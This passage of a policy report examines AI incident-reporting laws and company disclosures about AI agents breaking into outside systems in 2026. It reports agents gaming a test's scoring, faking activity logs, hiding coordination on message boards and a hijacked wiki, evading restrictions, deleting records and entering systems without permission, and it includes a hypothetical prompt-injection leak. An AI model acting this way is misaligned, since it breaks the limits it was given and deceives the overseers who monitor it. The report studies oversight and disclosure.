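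Tech Policy Press suggested that companies would benefit too, because public discussion would otherwise focus on tests designed to make AI systems fail. Its argument that donated chats avoid a privacy problem of social media, where one person's feed contains other people's posts, is too optimistic because chats often describe other people too.

Often, only the research team can see donated conversations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used conversations that the researchers will not release and will delete within three years of finishing the study. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used histories that a data company paid people to share, and it reports only aggregate results. Readers of such studies have to trust the researchers instead of the AI company. The researchers usually have less to lose than the company from an unflattering result, but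 nobody can recheck their work after they delete the data.

Stronger anonymity can also reduce donors' control. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned participants that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request, because they kept no record of whose it was.

| Method | What a researcher could check | Who could refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Secure query | How common a behaviour is among all users | The data holder or the system's operator |
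| Clean room | Whether the company's labels match the conversations | Usually the company, unless a law requires access |
| Controlled-access archive | How individuals' use changes, and whether earlier findings hold up | The archive or whoever sets its terms |
| Donated conversations | What happened in real chats, and how it relates to survey answers | Each user, and sometimes the company whose tool they need |

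### One incident in four versions

Suppose a developer sells clinics an AI agent that reads email and books appointments. An attacker sends one clinic an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending 40 patients' records to the attacker. The developer discovers the leak six days later (day 0) and finishes the repair on day 20.

The table shows what each audience might receive. The days are illustrative and do not come from any law. Patients, the regulator and researchers can also read the public version.

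| Information | Affected patient | Regulator | Vetted researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, product and version | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Immediate precautions | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Records leaked | Day 1, own records only | Day 1, estimate; day 30, full account | Day 30, totals | Day 30, totals |
| Name of the clinic | Day 1 | Day 1 | Withheld | Withheld |
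| Timeline, cause and repair | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Earlier incidents of the same kind | Day 30, number | Day 30, full reports | Day 30, number | Day 30, number |
| Number of emails the agent has handled | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Text of the attacker's email | Withheld | Day 5 | Day 45, in a clean room | Withheld until a review on day 180 |
| Agent's logs | Day 30, own entries on request | Day 30, or earlier on request | Day 45, in a clean room, without names | Withheld |
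| List of withheld items and reasons | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

The patients can take precautions on day 1, and other clinics can disconnect the agent from their email on day 2. Neither group needs the text of the attack, which could help somebody repeat it before the developer finishes the repair. On day 30, the public learns that the leak went unnoticed for six days. If the developer has found three such leaks in two million emails, readers can also calculate a rate, though the true rate would be higher if the developer missed any.

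The regulator can use the logs to check the developer's account, and the earlier reports to see whether the developer ignored a warning. The vetted researcher can test whether the repair still works when the instructions are reworded. If it does not, the researcher should first tell the developer and the regulator, then publish the finding without the working attack. The public would learn the result of a test it could not perform itself.

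The public version names the developer because other customers need to know who it is to protect themselves. It omits the clinic's name because the affected patients already know, and publishing it might reveal something about their health. The case for naming it would be stronger if the clinic had ignored the developer's instructions or failed to tell its patients.

### Problems with tiered disclosure

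The company will often decide which information goes into each tier, which gives it a great deal of power. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Even a short list of permitted reasons for removing information can be abused. A company allowed to remove confidential information, as Anthropic was in its pilot, might decide that an embarrassing failure rate is confidential.

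Accascina would have somebody else review the redactions, and the reviewer could use the published list of withheld items in the example to see where to look. But a reviewer cannot assess an incident that the company never reported. Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina in CircleID, objected that a body dependent on volunteered evidence would have little leverage. Accascina's modest defence was that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". Arnold and Llerena's proposal to give officials investigative powers answers this objection better, because officials could demand the logs.

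There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. A supporter of tiered disclosure could therefore propose naming the developer and protecting only employees, customers and users. This would make it easier to hold developers accountable, but it would remove some of the protection that is meant to make companies candid.

Secure queries can also reveal private information when somebody combines the answers. Suppose one query shows that 60 users in a town discussed bankruptcy, and a second, which excludes people who write in Finnish, shows 59. Anyone who knows the town's only Finnish-writing user can now tell that this person discussed bankruptcy, even though both answers would pass a minimum group size of 50. Adding noise to the answers helps, but under differential privacy, 20 queries with an epsilon of 0.5 each can add up to a total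 epsilon of 10, which is a weak guarantee.

The system's operator could record every query, reject those that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and limit the total privacy loss. The limit would have to cover all researchers together, since two of them could share their answers. This would protect users better, but researchers could run fewer queries. If the company decided which ones to run, it could use up the allowance on harmless questions, so it would be better for an independent body to decide.

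People who donate conversations may differ from other users in ways that researchers cannot measure. Tech Policy Press acknowledged this, and a reader of the Center's article pointed out that its proposals would miss children. The Center responded by pursuing both donations and access to company data. Researchers could use each source to help correct the other. If 5% of donated conversations concerned health, compared with 2% of all conversations on the service, researchers would know that the donors were unusual in at least that respect. They could also use the donated conversations to test the company's method of identifying health questions. These checks would do little to correct for groups missing from both sources.

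Finally, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. By the time it is due to end, journalists may have lost interest, the employees who understood the incident may have left, and the evidence may be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues noted that the EU AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and warned that a slow attack might go unrecognised for longer. A time limit works better if the company has to preserve the evidence until the restriction ends, and if the information then becomes public automatically unless the company persuades a reviewer to extend the restriction.

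Accascina also wanted outsiders involved from the start, because a system's categories and working habits are hard to change once people depend on them. The precedent was the management of internet names and addresses, where the American government published its plan for private-sector coordination in 1998 but did not finish handing over its oversight role until 2016.

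## What incident-reporting laws let the public see

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted a simple form of tiered disclosure. Companies must report their most serious AI incidents to a government agency, while the public gets a summary or nothing. In principle, officials could use the reports to hold companies accountable on the public's behalf, but they would need enough detail to judge a company's conduct, and voters would need a way to tell whether the officials had acted.

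### What companies must tell California

California passed the first of these state laws, which became the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Scott Wiener wrote it as a state senator after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

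Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

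SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three categories therefore apply only after serious harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena objected that the government and the public would know about a disaster on that scale without a report.

The fourth category can include near misses, but only if several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena tried applying these conditions to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI, or they might only have used every available means to finish their task. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. It was much harder to argue that an event with limited damage and no injuries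 showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company may need a long investigation to settle such questions, yet it has to settle them before it knows whether it must report.

Officials also concluded that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, according to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI but does little to establish a catastrophic risk.

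The developer must report a qualifying incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires the reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

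A developer could meet these requirements in one paragraph, without identifying the cause, the people harmed or the repair. Anthropic published far more than this in 2025 about bugs that only made Claude's answers worse. The incident section also gives Cal OES no power to demand logs or interview staff. The Attorney General enforces the law and has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which could produce a much fuller account than the form would have. But Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts California's maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which would probably worry a large developer less than the publicity.

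### Who can read California's reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. A journalist therefore cannot use the Act to make Cal OES release a report, even long after the developer has fixed the fault, because the exemption has no end date. The developer is free to publish its own account.

The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send summaries of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

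Cal OES and the Attorney General may, but do not have to, pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients does not include companies that might be the next victims. Arnold and Llerena thought governments should be able to warn those companies, and the public, where appropriate.

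The public's main source will be an annual summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not explicitly require it to publish the report. People will probably still be able to read it, since the Legislature's register of agency reports has a space for a link to each one.

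The summary could omit some incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule does not require anyone to notify the state. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would comply with SB 53, but the state might never have a record of its incidents.

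No summary or count of reports seems to have appeared yet. The State of California's register, as archived in August 2026, listed due dates from 2027 to 2038 and no completed report. The list in Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* also showed none that month. Cal OES says on its reporting page that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information", but nearly a year after the law took effect, the public did not know whether any developer had filed a report.

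Legislators seemed to know little more than the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. An absence of reports might therefore mean either that no incidents qualified or that companies had not reported those that did.

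### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the amendment brought the law "neatly into alignment with California". New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, however, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill, she said that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports.

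The Illinois law, SB 315, "closely mirrors" the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The consulting firm KPMG says the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is in charge and works with the state's attorney general. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so an event that California's definition excludes will probably be excluded by the others too.

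New York's deadline gives officials a better chance of responding while an incident is still under way, but no more information reaches the public. Arnold and Llerena were also puzzled that some of the state laws restrict what agencies can share from developers' assessments of internal use, which might contain the earliest signs of a national security problem. It is less clear how much of an incident report New York or Illinois would release on request.

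### The European Union

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, but only the one for general-purpose models has much practical effect now. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The reporting deadline will then usually be 15 days, but ten if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

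Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty, and the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026.

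The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Their reports must also explain the cause, so the AI Office could learn much more about an incident than Cal OES could, especially if it was a cyberattack that injured nobody.

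Article 78 requires the authorities to keep some information confidential, including trade secrets, other confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would undermine an investigation or public security. It doesn't make whole reports confidential, so the Commission could probably publish a count of incidents or a short account of one, but neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires it to publish anything. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena hoped that American officials would benefit.

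EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under a separate regulation. The Commission can refuse to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An applicant might well fail to show such an interest, but SB 53's exemption has no similar test.

The table compares the duties for which the deadline and the rules on publication are both reasonably clear.

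| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Regular public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days | Anonymised, annual, from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports from the new office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | None required |
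| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | National authority | 15 days | None required |

### Two incidents at five companies

Anonymised summaries work poorly when a law covers only a handful of companies. Suppose it covers five, which together report two incidents in a year. If the agency publishes only the number of incidents, the companies stay anonymous but the public learns nothing about what went wrong.

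Suppose the agency also says that the first incident occurred in March and involved a model whose weights anyone could download. If only two of the five companies release weights, and one of them did not do so until June, the agency has identified the company, even though neither fact looks revealing on its own.

Readers could also narrow the list themselves, however carefully the agency chose its words. Journalists would ask all five companies whether they had reported an incident, and those that had not would readily say so. After three denials, only two companies would remain. If those two had reported one incident each, each would recognise its own and know that the other was its rival's.

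The methods that protect chatbot users would not help much here. A minimum group size of five would hide the count. If the agency wrote "fewer than five" instead, readers could not rule out zero. Adding random noise at the fairly strict setting described earlier (an epsilon of 0.5) would change the count by about two on average, as much as the count itself.

If the agency combined five years of reports, it might have ten to summarise, but they would still come from the same five companies, and the public would have waited a long time for a summary. Covering more companies would do more to conceal which ones had reported.

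Requiring companies to report less severe events would also let the public see more. If the five companies filed 40 reports in a year, the agency might publish that 12 of the incidents involved AI agents entering other organisations' systems and that nine went unnoticed for more than a week. Readers would learn something about how AI systems fail but couldn't match most incidents to a company, unless one company accounted for nearly all of them. With a high reporting threshold, officials receive fewer reports and can safely publish less about each one.

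Even with only two reports, the agency could publish how many came from developers and how many from the public, how long it took to review them, and whether it passed any to another authority. This information would reveal little about the incidents, but it would let voters judge the agency's work.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence for future laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had convened, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explained in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise,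 and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

On this view, a confidential report can be valuable even if the public never reads it. Cal OES may share it with legislators, who could use it to decide whether a rule needs changing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

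California started revising its law within a year, as supporters would have hoped, but the evidence that prompted the revision came largely from public disclosures. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, Newsom referred to "revelations" about AI agents hacking other companies and asked for a definition that would cover "recently reported incidents". OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the best-known of those incidents. If it had told nobody and Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, SB 53 would probably not have brought it to legislators' attention.

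Verification is also weaker for incidents than the slogan implies. Cal OES can read the paragraph a developer submits, but SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to look for incidents the developer left out. Singer and colleagues acknowledged that California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well, and some now work for organisations with a stake in it. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

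Critics think the laws set reporting thresholds too high and keep the reports too confidential. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could teach officials or the public. Unexpected events, signs that a model has advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security might qualify, whether or not anyone was hurt. Agencies could adjust the list as they learned which events mattered. Arnold and Llerena also want more attention to unreleased models, since developers may use their most capable systems internally with fewer safeguards.

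A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the state did not want SB 53 to require a report on every security problem at an AI company. That is reasonable, but the Hugging Face break-in was not routine, and a four-item report would have taken OpenAI very little effort. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed.

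### Proposed changes in California

OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, but might miss an agent that escaped its controls without leaving the developer's network.

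The state's own recommendations followed in November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they included expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order a shutdown in an emergency. The announcement mentioned dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

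On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put many of these ideas into law. La (2026) reported in *Is one death from AI too many?* that the bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Companies would also have to disclose loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's office still considered it unclear whether any incident from the previous year had been reportable under SB 53.

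AB 1 would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, that AB 1 lowers the model-size threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure. More companies and more reportable incidents would make it easier for Cal OES to write an informative summary without identifying anyone, but would not by themselves give the public access to the reports.

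The bill's most important change may be to put state-assigned independent evaluators inside the largest developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described this proposal alongside a second bill, SB 27, which would make developers publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and serving customers. SB 27 shows that lawmakers are willing to make named companies publish information regularly, although the figures would not cover incidents.

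A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed and displaced SB 53's reporting rules, the public's access to information about incidents would depend on what the federal law required instead.

### What would settle the question

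The first annual summary from Cal OES will show how much the agency is willing to publish, but probably not whether companies are obeying the law. SB 53's incident section requires a developer to explain why a reported incident qualifies, but not to tell Cal OES about incidents it decided did not qualify. If the summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or companies failed to report incidents.

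An auditor with access to both the companies' logs and the state's files could check whether companies report the incidents they should. If the auditor found 20 incidents that met the legal definition, confidential reporting would look reliable if companies had reported 19 of them on time, but two reports would show that it had failed. The auditor could publish either result without naming a company. It would also help to know what officials did with the reports, such as whether they made a developer fix a fault or warned another company in time.

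Legislators could start by asking Cal OES, for each incident that has become public, whether the developer had reported it, when, and what the agency did next. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to share reports with the Legislature, so it could answer without a new law.

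## What AI companies disclosed about incidents, and when

Much of what the public learned in 2026 about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems came from disclosures that no American law required. AI companies decided whether to publish, when, and in how much detail. Some wrote long, self-critical reports, while others confirmed an incident only after a journalist or outside researcher had discovered it.

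### Six weeks of disclosures about Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, five days after AI agents first ran commands on its servers and four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had closed the flaws, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model had powered the agent and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, but the notice gave users enough information to take precautions.

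*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. A monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents on July 19, and they connected the agents to the attack on July 20. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on July 21. It identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, named the hacking test they had been taking, and acknowledged that the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". Readers could not tell from this that the alert had come three days after Hugging Face's notice.

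On July 28, OpenAI further disclosed that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It said the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more accounts during other tests. On July 29, Hugging Face published a fuller post-mortem with code and evidence from its systems. A week later, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI's staff disclosed that the agents had coordinated on an improvised message board, and that agents had used such boards in training since May.

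California did not require any of this. On August 10, a state official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That finding gave the public no new information about the attack, but it confirmed that further details would depend on OpenAI's cooperation or an investigation.

OpenAI disclosed the facts that reflected worst on it on August 26, in a 37-page technical report. The report's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described a second warning from the full report. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that some early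 signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

According to the report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had not applied its software for monitoring models' reasoning to these tests. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

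By then OpenAI had answered many of the questions Arnold and Llerena raised in July, including how it detected the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. Forlini noted that the report still omitted the exact prompt the agents received. The answers came five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, and the two missed warnings were among the last facts to appear. The July statement alone made OpenAI's monitoring look better than the full record did.

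### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. This left out the first message boards in May and most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which continued until July 19.

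The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, their attempts at concealment and their collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
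- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered;
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work.

Within those limits, they had a lot of access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could describe the terms and say whether a removal mattered. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they marked. One marked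 passage concerned how the company trained and used the main model.

The access improved the public account. OpenAI's July statement had described the models as looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scoring. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked in the record. In a summary of its own findings published the same day, OpenAI agreed that most agents already had the answers.

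There was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several errors in the model's work, warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Critics objected mostly to the scope. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quoted David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who said that the investigators' "access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company. Krueger wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had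 said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. The list of excluded topics supports Calvin's criticism. The investigation explained what the agents did, but customers and legislators would also want to know how OpenAI had handled the warnings, and they had only the company's own account of that.

### The incident OpenAI did not announce

Nine days later, on September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported another incident for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, and from May had used it to share ways of cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and disguising their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

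Outside researchers had found the activity in late August while searching the web for traces of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode.

Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at the broader pattern, but that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach. SiliconANGLE reported that the company acknowledged on September 5 that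 it had not disclosed the incident publicly.

OpenAI's August summary had mentioned "rare cases" in which agents communicated through side channels during training, and gave a made-up example of a message hidden in a web address. It did not name a site or say how often this had happened. Such a general description may help other developers, but the wiki's moderator could not have recognised the incident from it.

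OpenAI's main defence was that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This has some merit because, as The Next Web pointed out, the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI did, however, report the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan also quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston wanted wider legal duties so that the public would hear of the next incident whichever company it came from.

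Fortune reported on September 9 that the researchers had identified further sites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had posted messages or shared data. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit in California, told Reuters that he had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July. These findings concerned the broader pattern that investigators from METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

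### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's July statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and identified three incidents by the next day. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating from April. On July 27 Anthropic told the affected organisations it could reach, and on July 30 it published its findings. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by publication had noticed the break-ins.

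The report described each attack, the model responsible and the model's stated reasoning. It did not identify the victims, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to name them. Withholding the names seems reasonable, since the public could assess Anthropic's conduct without knowing which companies had weak passwords.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

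Anthropic also corrected its diagnosis. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. Further tests suggested that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also added that one model had deleted records, which was missing from the July account. An early report can mislead people if nobody follows it up, which is a good argument for requiring a second one.

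METR received better terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. However, METR has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute publicly reported a further incident on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests. Because the Institute ran the test, it did not have to wait for the developer to find the problem.

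Meta disclosed much less. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by the news outlet The Information that the model had broken into an unidentified company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach on August 5. It told Fortune that it was investigating and would publish "a full retrospective". In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) said on NPR that the company's statement was very brief and vague. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of frontier models.

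Google was slower still, confirming only in September that its Gemini model had carried out break-ins in May. In July, after the break-ins but before Google confirmed them, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had avoided similar events.

Meta and Anthropic both named Irregular, a company that tests AI models, as the partner whose misconfigured environment had left their models connected to the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a news report that says Irregular also ran Google's test and was involved in a similar incident at OpenAI. People could see that the incidents involved the same contractor only because the companies had named it. If each had blamed "a third party", Irregular's other customers would not have known to check their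 own tests.

The table compares the incidents. "Time to publication" runs from the event itself, or from the earliest event where there were several.

| Incident | Who found it | Who told the public first | Time to publication | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's statement | Several updates and a 37-page report |
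| OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers, though OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks | The researchers and the press, September 4 | About 4 months | A short statement |
| Anthropic: first three | Anthropic | Anthropic, July 30 | 3 to 4 months | An account of each attack, without victims' names |
| Anthropic: fourth | Anthropic | Anthropic, September 9 | About 8 months | A brief preliminary assessment |
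| Meta | Unclear | The press, early August | Unclear | A short statement and a promise of more |
| Google | Unclear | Google, in September, after a journalist's question | About 4 months | Confirmation to the press |

Anthropic did not know about its incidents for months, then published the first three within a week of finding them. If the accounts given to Reuters are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki but waited to disclose it. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have affected only OpenAI. Shortening Anthropic's delays would have required a rule that made companies look for incidents.

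### The dismissals at OpenAI

People familiar with the matter told Reuters what OpenAI had known about the wiki, and the METR and Redwood investigators relied partly on conversations with OpenAI's researchers. How freely employees can talk therefore affects what outsiders can learn. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

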